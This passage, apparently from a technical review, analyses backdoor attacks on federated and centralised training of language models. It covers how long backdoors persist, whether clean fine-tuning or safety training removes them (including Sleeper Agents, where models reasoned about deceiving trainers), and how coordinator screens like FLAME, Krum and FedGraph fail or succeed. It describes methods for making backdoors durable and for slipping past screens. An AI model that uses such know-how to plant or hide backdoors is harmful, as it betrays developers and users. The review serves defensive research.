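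Published lifespans don't all follow this definition. Zhang and colleagues' wording ends the lifespan at the first drop below the threshold, but their formula uses the last round above it. These give different lifespans if a backdoor weakens and then recovers, as happened in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier. In *SDBA*, a later study of durable attacks, Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) give a formula that counts from the start of the attack. But they must have counted from the end, because they report a lifespan of 36 rounds for an attack that lasted 100 rounds and describe it as the time after the attack ended.

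The choice of threshold can affect a backdoor's measured lifespan as much as the choice of attack does. In one of Choe and colleagues' tests, the same backdoor had a lifespan of 107 rounds at a threshold of 50% and 218 rounds at 3%.

### The toy model without the attacker

In the toy model, each honest participant's training removes a share λ of the backdoor's strength b in every round. Once the attacker has gone, every participant does this, so

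b(t) = b(0)(1 − λ)ᵗ

The backdoor's strength halves every ln 2 / −ln(1 − λ) rounds, which is about 34 rounds for λ = 0.02 and three for λ = 0.2. If λ is zero, the backdoor never fades. A larger federation makes a backdoor harder to plant but doesn't make an existing one fade faster, because averaging ten models that each have strength (1 − λ)b gives the same result as averaging a hundred.

The success rate falls at a different rate from b. The earlier illustration converts b into a refusal rate through log-odds. With λ = 0.02 and ten participants, b settles at 0.74 and the model refuses 94% of triggered prompts. After the attacker leaves, the backdoor's lifespan is 19 rounds if the threshold is a 50% refusal rate and 61 rounds if it is 3%.

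If the attacker had reached b = 1, the success rate would have been only slightly higher, at 99.8%, but the lifespan at 50% would have been 34 rounds. The success rate when the attacker leaves is therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this. In their main language task, 40 rounds of a plain attack reached 100% success with every trigger. For one trigger, the backdoor lasted 17 rounds after 40 rounds of attack and 108 rounds after 100 rounds of attack.

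### What sets the speed of forgetting

A short calculation shows where λ comes from. Suppose the honest participants' loss rises by (h/2)b² as the backdoor gets stronger, where h measures how much the backdoor hurts the model on honest data. The gradient is hb, so one training step of size η removes ηhb. If each participant takes E steps per round, then

λ = 1 − (1 − ηh)ᴱ ≈ Eηh

The approximation holds when λ is small. The value of h depends on how often honest data contains the trigger or similar text, so it is large for a common phrase and close to zero for a nonsense word.

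The learning rate η and the number of local steps E matter just as much, and they vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of Zhao and colleagues, but their participants took at most 15 local steps per round, while Zhao and colleagues' participants went through their whole datasets. A backdoor that lasts 50 rounds in one federation may therefore have survived a very different amount of honest training from one that lasts 50 rounds in another. Training schedules also often lower the learning rate towards the end, which should help a backdoor planted late to survive.

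The diversity of the data has an effect too, because λ is an average over the participants:

λ = Σₖ pₖλₖ

Suppose only one hospital in ten has records that resemble the trigger, and its training alone would remove 20% of the backdoor per round. With equal weights, λ is 0.02, because averaging dilutes this hospital's correction just as it dilutes the attacker's update.

The calculation leaves out the disturbance to the backdoor when honest training moves the same weights for other reasons. The effect depends on how far the honest updates move those weights and whether the movements add up or cancel.

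### From one malicious round to lasting backdoors

Bagdasaryan and colleagues made the first measurements in 2018. They followed the shared model for 95 rounds after a single round of model replacement. The attack success rate gradually declined from almost 100%, both in an image classifier and in a 10-million-weight word predictor trained on Reddit posts.

Backdoors triggered by common phrases faded faster than those triggered by rare ones. One of the weakest, which made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked for more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues associate both common triggers and rare answers with faster forgetting. This backdoor had a common trigger and a fairly rare answer, so it isn't clear from this example how much of the fading was due to the trigger.

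They also varied when the attack occurred within 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared from the word predictor, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Early in training, all participants are learning the same common patterns, so their updates are large and point the same way. Later updates largely cancel out. Federated fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been trained on the common patterns, so it may resemble the later phase, in which backdoors last longer.

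Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack, Neurotoxin, to make backdoors last. It uses an earlier observation that honest training mostly changes a small share of the weights. Neurotoxin stores the backdoor in the other weights, which honest participants are slow to overwrite. Choe and colleagues built on this idea and also confined the backdoor to particular layers.

The table gives backdoor lifespans, in rounds, for next-word prediction on Reddit posts. The LSTM has about 10 million weights, and GPT-2, a small transformer, has 124 million. Each round had ten participants, one of them malicious while the attack lasted. In the plain attack, the malicious participant did not try to choose where to store the backdoor.

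| Study, model and trigger | Rounds of attack | Threshold | Plain attack | Neurotoxin | SDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, LSTM, phrase about nationalities | 40 | 50% | 11 | 67 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, LSTM, phrase about nationalities | 100 | 50% | 55 | 235 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, LSTM, phrase about roads | 40 | 50% | 18 | 54 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, LSTM, phrase about roads | 100 | 50% | 159 | 173 | – |
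| Choe and colleagues, LSTM, phrase about nationalities | 100 | 3% | 36 | 118 | 166 |
| Choe and colleagues, GPT-2, phrase about skin colour | 30 | 50% | 355 | 391 | 565 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise Neurotoxin as doubling a backdoor's durability, but in these four rows the improvement ranges from 9% to a factor of six. Neurotoxin helped most with triggers made of common words, which honest participants' training would otherwise overwrite quickly. It raised the backdoor's lifespan from 32 rounds to 122 when the trigger was a single common word.

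The two studies don't agree well where they overlap. After 100 rounds of the plain attack with phrases about nationalities, Zhang and colleagues' LSTM stayed above 50% for 55 rounds. Choe and colleagues' LSTM fell below 3% after 36 rounds, even though 3% is a much easier threshold to stay above. Choe and colleagues used no defence in this test, whereas Zhang and colleagues limited the size of updates, which should have weakened the backdoor. Both studies give one figure per setting, so the disagreement may come from differences in training or from chance. Either way, the exact lifespans probably don't apply to other federations.

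In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding a little random noise to the shared model cut the lifespan of the plain attack's backdoor from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 41. The noise affects all weights equally, including those that honest training rarely changes, so Neurotoxin loses part of its advantage.

### Why the small transformer remembered longer

Both studies found that backdoors lasted longer in GPT-2 than in the LSTM. Zhang and colleagues concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from models with more capacity, but the two models also differ in architecture. Choe and colleagues trained their LSTM from scratch but started GPT-2 from pretrained weights. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attack began in the first round for GPT-2 and in round 2,000 for the LSTM.

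The evidence that a backdoor lasts longer in rarely moved weights is much weaker for GPT-2. Neurotoxin extended the lifespan by only 10% in Choe and colleagues' test, and Zhang and colleagues saw no significant benefit. SDBA did better. Choe and colleagues got the longest lifespan in GPT-2 when they confined the backdoor to one type of layer and used all the weights in it, including those that move most. They suggest that a transformer has so many weights that honest participants' updates don't easily overwrite the backdoor, which would make avoiding particular weights unnecessary.

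Larger groups of attackers can plant backdoors that barely fade. In *BackFed*'s tests of model replacement, described earlier, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attackers stopped. In the toy model, a backdoor starting at full strength would need a λ below about 0.0015 to last that long. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) similarly reports that a backdoor in an image classifier became more persistent as the malicious share rose from 10% to 25%, and calls it "effectively irreversible" above a small threshold. These results are weaker evidence about a lone attacker, who may leave before the backdoor is as firmly established.

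### Can honest training serve as a defence?

Seddik and colleagues use the term "backdoor absorption" for the fading of a backdoor under honest training, and they propose using it as a defence. In their setup, trainers update the model one at a time. They define the absorption lifespan π as the maximum number of consecutive honest steps after which the attack success rate is still above a threshold.

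An attacker who keeps returning can prevent the backdoor from being lost. If each malicious step fully restores the backdoor, it is lost only after π + 1 honest steps in a row. The expected wait for such a run follows the formula for the attacker's expected wait for t selections in a row, with 1 − p in place of p and π + 1 in place of t.

In one of their image-classifier tests, Seddik and colleagues set π to 27 based on several training runs. If the attacker leaves for good, the backdoor drops below the threshold after 28 steps. If the attacker stays and gets a tenth of the steps, the formula predicts that this drop will take about 181 steps on average, and the attacker may soon plant the backdoor again.

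Their main experiment had 100 trainers, half of them malicious, and none of them left. Absorption alone did almost nothing, leaving the attack success rate at 99.5%. When the owner also checked a tenth of the steps and less often picked the trainers it caught, the rate fell to 7.2%. The checks gradually push malicious trainers out, which gives honest training time to remove the backdoor. A consortium that expels a participant might benefit in the same way, but this experiment is weak evidence because the model was a small image classifier and one step by one trainer is much less training than a federated round.

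In a peer-to-peer network, a backdoor can become ineffective even if honest training removes none of it. Suppose the attacker leaves a network like the one in Biswas et al. when its three neighbours have a backdoor strength of 0.5 and the other twelve nodes have 0.1. Repeated averaging brings all 15 nodes to about 0.16. With the log-odds used above, the success rate at the former neighbours falls from 50% to about 2%. But every node's model still contains some of the backdoor, and a returning attacker could build on it.

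### What changes with large models and adapters

The experiments on billion-parameter models don't measure how long a backdoor lasts once its source is gone, because the source is never removed. Chen and colleagues' attackers were active from the first round onwards, and the affected participants in Zhao and colleagues' study kept their poisoned data for all 100 rounds. Zhu and colleagues think honest updates would probably weaken a backdoor planted early, so their malicious coordinator waits until training is over to plant one.

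The closest evidence from a federated setting comes from Li and colleagues, who found that a chat model's compliance with harmful requests barely changed after the malicious participants left. Their attack had no trigger, so it shows that damage can outlast the attackers, but not that a backdoor would.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested triggers in a language model, though without federated training. Continued training on clean data slowly reduced the attack success rate. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, even though every mixture had reached almost perfect success. This is further evidence that backdoors with equal success rates can differ in strength.

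Adapters might make a backdoor fade faster, because the backdoor has to be stored in the same few weights that every honest participant is training. The adapter in Ye and colleagues' set-up has only about 4 million weights, fewer than the LSTM, whereas the participants training GPT-2 could change all 124 million. A larger model therefore doesn't necessarily give an attacker more weights to work with.

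A rough calculation suggests that honest training is much more likely to disturb a backdoor in an adapter than one in a full weight matrix. An adapter's matrix A turns the representation z of a piece of text into r numbers, Az. When a participant trains B on an honest text with representation z, the layer's response to a trigger with representation z′ changes in proportion to the dot product (Az)·(Az′), so it doesn't change if the two vectors are perpendicular. For random directions, the squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/r, which is 1/8 for an adapter of rank 8, compared with 1/4,096 for a full matrix with 4,096 inputs. However, representations of real text don't point in random directions, and disturbances from different examples may cancel out.

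When a participant attacks during federated LoRA training, the backdoor is in the adapter itself, so honest participants can overwrite it directly. They therefore don't face the obstacle that Luong and Chen (2026) describe in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. Luong and Chen found that LoRA fine-tuning on clean data often leaves backdoors working, but those backdoors were in the pretrained weights, which LoRA cannot change. The adapter could only outweigh them, and it was usually far too small to do so. They derive a minimum scaling for the adapter that grows in proportion to σ₀/σ_Δ, where σ₀ and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the pretrained matrix and the adapter's product BA can stretch a vector.

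To settle the question, researchers would have to fine-tune a chat model with at least 7 billion weights in a federation of about ten participants, remove the attacker once the trigger works reliably, and continue for 100 rounds or more. They would measure success with and without the trigger after each round, and repeat the test with rare and common triggers. A second federation that trains all the weights would separate the effect of adapters from that of model size. Even a short-lived backdoor could be enough for an attacker. Biswas and colleagues trained for only 24 rounds, so if the attacker left halfway through, a backdoor that lasts 12 rounds could still work in the finished model.

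## Does the backdoor survive later fine-tuning and safety training?

After federated training ends, many participants will train the finished model further. A hospital may fine-tune it on its own records, and a company may give it safety training before release. This later training involves neither the attacker nor the averaging of participants' updates. In published tests, it has reduced the backdoor's success rate on triggered inputs by anywhere from zero to more than 90 percentage points. Most of these tests used centralised training, in which one party holds all the data, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors planted during federated training.

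### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Retraining a suspect model on clean data is an old defence. It relies on neural networks' tendency to forget what they learned earlier when they train on something else, as Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*. But clean data, like honest participants' data, doesn't contain the trigger, so it can change the triggered behaviour only indirectly, through weights that the model uses for both triggered and ordinary prompts.

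Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate this side effect for a single training step of size η:

new L_trigger ≈ L_trigger − η(∇L_trigger · ∇L_clean)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so the loss on triggered prompts rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are perpendicular, the backdoor does not change. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. The estimate is reliable only for small steps, because both gradients change as training continues.

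Zhan and colleagues tested coding assistants in a centralised setting. A comment in a program's code made the assistant issue a command that would send secret credentials to the attacker. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Before this fine-tuning, the product of the gradients was negative in all three models, as the formula predicts for a backdoor that fades. Later reinforcement learning on coding tasks changed the success rates by at most one percentage point.

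A backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives later fine-tuning, as it does when federated training continues without the attacker. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one backdoored model and found that, after clean fine-tuning, the initially weakest backdoor had a 23% success rate and the strongest had 95%.

An attacker who controls the whole model before release can design the backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model and aligned its gradient with that of clean training. After clean fine-tuning, it still worked 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the original version. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while one built to last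 kept over 99%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists an attack in which the backdoor emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model.

These results probably overstate what one participant in a federation could do, because it controls only its own update, and nobody seems to have tested whether such preparation survives averaging with other participants' updates. In one case, planting the backdoor also did damage that a developer would surely notice. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 101 of 300 coding tasks before they added the backdoor and 20 afterwards.

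### Removal and deactivation

Later training has removed a backdoor if the model is no more likely to show the attacker's behaviour, and no quicker to relearn it, than a model that never had the backdoor. If triggered prompts get normal answers but the weights still contain enough of the backdoor for the behaviour to return easily, the training has only deactivated it.

A low attack success rate cannot distinguish the two. It shows that the backdoor is inactive, and even that only approximately, since zero successes on 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Researchers who know the trigger can go further in three ways:

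- They can continue training on different clean data and keep measuring, to see whether the behaviour comes back.
- They can teach the behaviour again, both to the treated model and to a control model that never had the backdoor, and compare how many examples each one needs.
- They can compare the models' internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger.

The second test gives a simple measure:

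savings = 1 − N_treated / N_control

Here N is the number of triggered examples a model needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 50%. If the control needs 200 examples and the treated model needs 50, the savings are 0.75, which is good evidence that much of the backdoor remained. Savings near zero suggest that the backdoor was removed. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't run any of these tests.

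*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence in which the model's owner adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping that the original, unknown one disappears as well. In 115 experiments with centralised training on an 8-billion-parameter model that can use tools such as email, adding the known backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original trigger still had some effect, and sometimes it set off the new backdoor's action instead of its own. Training the known backdoor away then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

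Huang and colleagues also show that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. In one version of the clean-up, they trained the model to announce the known trigger and then decline the harmful action. It still recognised the trigger every time but no longer obeyed it. In a model they examined internally, traces of the original trigger remained in the middle layers after its answers had returned to normal. But they had built their backdoors to announce the trigger with a set phrase, which makes recognition much easier to measure than it would be in a real attack.

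The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded work on hidden backdoors for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that completely removing backdoors is still an unsolved problem and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

### "Sleeper Agents" and a later replication

Much of the concern about surviving backdoors goes back to Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of centralised training. Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke unsafe behaviour and then train against it. According to the paper's abstract, backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models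 trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that survival depends heavily on details of the training. It tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, backdoored to repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt began with a marker. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four of the five. The exception was one of the small models, although *Sleeper Agents* had found that backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

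The pirate style probably helped because it changes every answer, including answers to prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had only deactivated it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training and came back later. A single test that finds no backdoor during a clean-up is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is permanently gone.

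Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed to remove the backdoor from the 70-billion-weight models by more than a factor of ten, but it also noticeably reduced the models' general abilities. The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning on three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and removed the backdoors with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original study suggested.

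Backdoors can also enter a model during pre-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch in a centralised setting, poisoning 0.1% of the training text. After instruction tuning and preference training, the attacks that made the model produce gibberish, reveal its prompt, or shift its stated beliefs still had a measurable effect. The fourth attack, a jailbreak backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, did not measurably persist. This is probably because safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which counter the jailbreak, but no examples that counter producing gibberish after a rare string.

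### Does preference training remove the backdoor?

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed a jailbreak backdoor through several stages of centralised training. The researchers first fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on instructions that included some poisoned examples. Compliance with harmful requests could exceed 90% with the trigger, an ordinary English sentence, but stayed near zero without it.

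They then used two methods to train the models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these pairs. The other method trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers. With clean preference data, both methods brought triggered compliance close to zero in all four models.

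Sanderson and colleagues conclude that this training deactivates the backdoor but doesn't eliminate it. Their main evidence is that the backdoor worked again when they also poisoned the preference data. With the reward model, poisoned preferences alone had almost no effect, but combined with the earlier poisoning they produced a working backdoor in all but the smallest model.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the poisoned preference training in those runs came straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, when the backdoor was still active. It may have maintained a working backdoor rather than revived a dormant one. To show that a dormant backdoor remains, researchers have to suppress it with clean training and then try to reactivate it. Sanderson and colleagues did this in a three-stage test. Clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and poisoned reward training afterwards could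 not reactivate it.

Another of their tests does give some evidence that part of the backdoor remains. They used one trigger in the fine-tuning data and a different one in the DPO data, then had a clean reward model score an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The fine-tuning backdoor may therefore have partly survived, although the model could also have begun to respond to the fine-tuning trigger a little as it does to the DPO trigger.

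The more practical danger for a federation may be a participant that poisons the fine-tuning and later contributes preference data, because it could maintain a backdoor that clean preference training would have suppressed.

### Two tests closer to federated training

Ersoy and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted by one participant survives safety training. They split the layers of a chat model with 1 billion weights into four equal parts and trained it on financial questions and answers. This training was decentralised but did not use federated averaging. The attacker, who held the second part, had worked out beforehand how to change it so that a trigger word would unlock harmful answers, and introduced the change gradually during the shared training.

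The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful requests when they included the trigger. A model fine-tuned without an attacker gave unsafe answers to 20%, because the financial training had weakened its refusals. Without the trigger, the attacked model behaved much like the unattacked one, according to *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by Gensyn, where Ersoy works. The trigger therefore accounts for roughly 74 of the 94 percentage points.

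Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model safety training on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of requests. But the safety training used only a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate and a third fewer steps. The learning rate mattered a lot for the sleeper agents, so stronger safety training might have removed more of the backdoor.

When the attacker made the whole change at the start instead of gradually, the same safety training erased the backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues don't explain the difference, but all of the fine-tuning came after the change and may have already weakened the backdoor before safety training. The sudden change also caused a large spike in the model's error on held-out data, so the other participants would have had a good chance of noticing it.

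The other test, by Zhu and colleagues, used federated averaging, but the attacker was the coordinator. Just before release, the coordinator planted a backdoor that made the model add an advertisement for a particular clinic when a user asked for a recommendation. A participant then fine-tuned its copy of the model on clean medical questions, with five question-and-answer pairs per step. The table also converts the reported success rates into log-odds, the scale used earlier for refusal rates.

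| Local training steps | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 95% | 87% | 85% | 80% | 42% | 15% | 8% |
| Log-odds | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | −0.3 | −1.7 | −2.4 |

Measured in log-odds, the success rate falls at a fairly steady pace for the first 60 steps, although the raw percentage seems to hold up for 20 steps and then collapse. Clean training was therefore weakening the backdoor from the start, even while most triggered prompts still produced the advertisement. Stopping after 20 steps, or 100 examples, would have achieved little, whereas 500 examples almost suppressed the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether it could return.

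Zhu and colleagues attribute the fading to the trigger, which depends on the meaning of a request rather than on a rare word. The backdoor did respond to meaning to some extent, since it still worked 92% of the time when users rephrased the request. Ordinary medical conversations may include similar requests answered without an advertisement, so clean training could oppose this backdoor directly. But Zhu and colleagues did not test a rare-word trigger for comparison. Their backdoor also came from a short burst of training at the very end, which may have made it easier to remove.

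### What decides whether a backdoor survives

The table compares the main tests that report success rates before and after later training.

| Study | How the backdoor entered | Trigger | Target behaviour | Later training | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Federated, by the coordinator | Request for a clinic | Advertisement | 100 clean local steps | 95% to 8% |
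| Ersoy and colleagues | Decentralised, split layers | One word | Unsafe compliance | Gentle safety training | 94% to over 60% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B model | Centralised | Code comment | Leaking credentials | Clean fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 100% to 20%, then 20% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Centralised | Ordinary sentence | Unsafe compliance | Clean preference training | Up to over 90%, to near 0% |

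**The trigger** should affect whether a backdoor survives, because clean data is more likely to counteract a common phrase than a rare string. Consistent with this, the backdoor triggered by a single word in Ersoy and colleagues' study survived well, while those triggered by the clinic request and the ordinary sentence did not. But the backdoor triggered by an unusual code comment also lost most of its power, and none of these studies compared a rare and a common trigger under the same later training. The evidence that the trigger matters is therefore suggestive at best.

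**The target behaviour** matters mainly in combination with the later training. Safety training targets unsafe compliance, so it should weaken a backdoor that causes it more than one that causes insults or refusals, and the results for poisoned pre-training support this. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions may do more against a refusal backdoor, because it rewards direct answers, but the main tests here don't include that kind of backdoor. In Ye and colleagues' federation, safety tuning repaired much of the damage that appeared without a trigger, but a backdoor is harder to remove when its trigger never appears in the safety data.

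Whether a backdoor survives probably depends most on the content and intensity of the later training. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks barely affected a backdoor that leaked credentials, while preference training on harmful requests suppressed a jailbreak backdoor. Longer training and higher learning rates remove more of the backdoor, but they can damage the model's other abilities.

None of these studies tests whether a model's owner can train out a backdoor that one participant planted through federated averaging. Such backdoors may be relatively easy to suppress because averaging often leaves them weak. In Biswas and colleagues' peer-to-peer network, the backdoor's average success rate in the attacker's neighbours' models ended at about 50% to 60%. If 20 training steps on clean data lowered the log-odds of success by as much as in Zhu and colleagues' test, a 50% success rate would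 fall to about 17%. This is a rough guess because the two backdoors have different triggers and targets.

How the owner handles the adapter could also matter. An owner who merges the federated adapter into the base model and then trains a new adapter faces the obstacle that Luong and Chen describe. Continuing to train the old adapter avoids this obstacle. An owner who has kept the adapter separate can also delete it. Deletion is certain to remove the backdoor if the base model is clean, but it also removes everything the model learned from the federation.

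## Can a coordinator spot the malicious update?

A coordinator that receives every update separately can screen them before averaging and reject suspicious ones or reduce their influence. In the most detailed test on language models, the best screen rejected nearly all the malicious updates when four of ten participants were attackers. With a single attacker, it rejected only about a third of the malicious updates and also rejected roughly one honest participant's update per round.

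A screen's accuracy has two measures, the true positive rate (the share of malicious updates it rejects) and the false positive rate (the share of honest updates it rejects).

### Size limits and noise

Some defences don't try to identify the attacker. With a size limit S, the coordinator replaces each update Δₖ with

Δₖ × min(1, S/‖Δₖ‖)

where ‖Δₖ‖ is the update's length. Such a limit blocks model replacement but, as explained earlier, only slows an attacker who persists over many rounds. FLAME, a defence from 2022 that combines several methods, sets S to the median length of the round's updates. A lone attacker can hardly shift this median, however long its own update is.

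In Chen and colleagues' federation, the attackers enlarged their updates only slightly, so cutting the updates back to their original length would have removed just a sixth of their influence. *BackFed* found that robust aggregation rules were better at stopping one enlarged update than subtle changes repeated over many rounds.

The coordinator can also add random noise to the average, hoping to drown out the backdoor. Differential privacy turns this into a guarantee. For any outcome of training,

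P(outcome with a participant) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

Chen and colleagues tested differential privacy with ε = 3 and a negligible δ. If the guarantee covers a participant's whole contribution, one attacker can multiply the chance that the model contains the backdoor by at most e³, or about 20. For example, a 0.1% chance without the attacker could rise to at most about 2%. For four attackers working together, the factor is e¹², or about 160,000, so the guarantee no longer meaningfully limits that chance.

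This noise reduced the success rate to 0% for all five triggers, even with four attackers, but it also made the model write strings of unrelated letters. A model that writes only unrelated letters can't produce insults, so the 0% rate doesn't show that the noise specifically removed the backdoor. FLAME's milder noise, used without its other steps, left success rates of 47% to 87%.

The adapter's size helps explain why a useful middle level of noise is hard to find. The adapter in these tests has 16,777,216 numbers, so adding noise of typical size s to each gives a total noise length of √16,777,216 × s, or 4,096s. Suppose an honest update has length 1 and the backdoor part has length 0.03 after averaging. To match the backdoor along its own direction, the noise needs s = 0.03, which gives it a total length of about 123, more than a hundred times that of the honest update. Noise from different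 rounds also partly cancels, so over 100 rounds it grows about tenfold, while 100 equal pushes towards the backdoor add up to 100 times one push.

### Comparing updates with one another

Other screens reject updates that differ too much from the rest. Krum gives each update a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ

Here n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers the coordinator wants to withstand. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score, while a variant, Multi-Krum, keeps several. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes both as selecting the updates closest to the rest.

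A backdoor may add very little to these distances. Suppose honest updates have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between any two is 2. If the attacker's update is an ordinary one plus a perpendicular backdoor part of length 0.3, its squared distance to each honest update is 2.09. An honest update that is 10% longer than the others has a squared distance of 2.21 to each of them, so Krum would discard it before the attacker's.

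The coordinator can also take the median of the proposed changes to each weight, or drop the extreme values and average the rest. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) points out that these rules were meant to stop attackers from sabotaging training as a whole. A backdoor doesn't need extreme values. If honest participants' changes to a weight are spread out, the attacker can stay within their range and still shift the median slightly, and small shifts across millions of weights can add up.

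FLAME first compares the directions of updates, ignoring their lengths. It groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and labels the remaining points as outliers. FLAME rejects the outliers, then applies its size limit and noise. FreqFed first rewrites each participant's weights as a mixture of slow and fast waves, using a transform also used in JPEG compression. It then clusters the slow components and averages only the largest cluster. Both methods assume that honest participants resemble one another more than they resemble the attacker.

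Chen and colleagues compared both methods with their own, FedGraph, in the Llama 2 federation, where four of the ten participants were attackers. The table shows averages across the five triggers.

| Screen | True positive rate | False positive rate | Success of the hostile-answer backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 68% |
| FLAME | 16% as reported | 50% | 74% |
| FreqFed | 23% | 52% | 72% |
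| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% | 0% |

The 16% for FLAME seems to leave out one trigger, since the five entries average 19%. Either way, FLAME rejected honest updates much more often than malicious ones. If it rejected 19% of malicious updates, about 3.2 malicious and 3.0 honest updates would remain in an average round, and the attackers' share would rise from 40% to just over half. This may be why the backdoor worked slightly better with FLAME than without any defence.

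### Why did FreqFed work in one study and fail in another?

Zhao and colleagues got a very different result for FreqFed when they studied poisoned data held by honest participants. Both FreqFed and Krum kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants were affected. With four of ten affected, the attack mostly succeeded without a defence, so the screens must have made a real difference. With only one affected, the attack almost never succeeded even without a defence, so the screens had little to block.

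The attackers in Chen and colleagues' tests used a much larger share of poisoned data than the affected participants in Zhao and colleagues' study, and they also enlarged their updates. Both should have made them easier to detect, so a subtler attack cannot easily explain why FreqFed failed there.

The honest updates probably matter more. Zhao and colleagues gave all participants data from the same distribution, so honest updates should have pointed in similar directions. Chen and colleagues gave participants texts of different lengths, which could make the directions of honest updates vary. The differences in learning rate and local steps described earlier may have added to this variation. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) also found that single measures of direction become unreliable when participants' data differ.

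Damaged models are another possible cause. The model trained with FreqFed had a reported perplexity of about 459,000, even worse than with plain averaging. If training had broken down, clustering the updates would have been close to meaningless.

Zhao and colleagues don't report which updates FreqFed rejected. It may have rejected many honest ones with little loss of accuracy, since participants with similar data can replace one another. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 1 to 2% on average with Krum and FreqFed. Chen and colleagues varied the diversity of the data for FedGraph but not for FreqFed. Running FreqFed in one federation with both similar and diverse data, and counting the updates it rejects, would settle much of the disagreement. FreqFed's good results may not carry over to a consortium whose members hold very different records.

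### How FedGraph detects a group of attackers

To find the unusually similar updates that attackers with a shared backdoor send, FedGraph's coordinator takes four steps in each round:

1. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of updates:

   sim(i, j) = (Δᵢ · Δⱼ) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δⱼ‖)

The coordinator can compare each pair of updates by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. It then draws a graph in which each participant is a point, and links two participants if their similarity exceeds 0.8. It describes each participant by three features of the graph and clusters these descriptions with HDBSCAN, requiring a cluster to contain more than half the participants. The coordinator gives participants outside the cluster zero weight and averages the updates from the rest.

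The three features are:

- **Degree**, the number of links a participant has.
- **Betweenness**, Σ σₛₜ(i)/σₛₜ, where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between participants s and t, and σₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i. It is high for a participant that connects otherwise separate groups.
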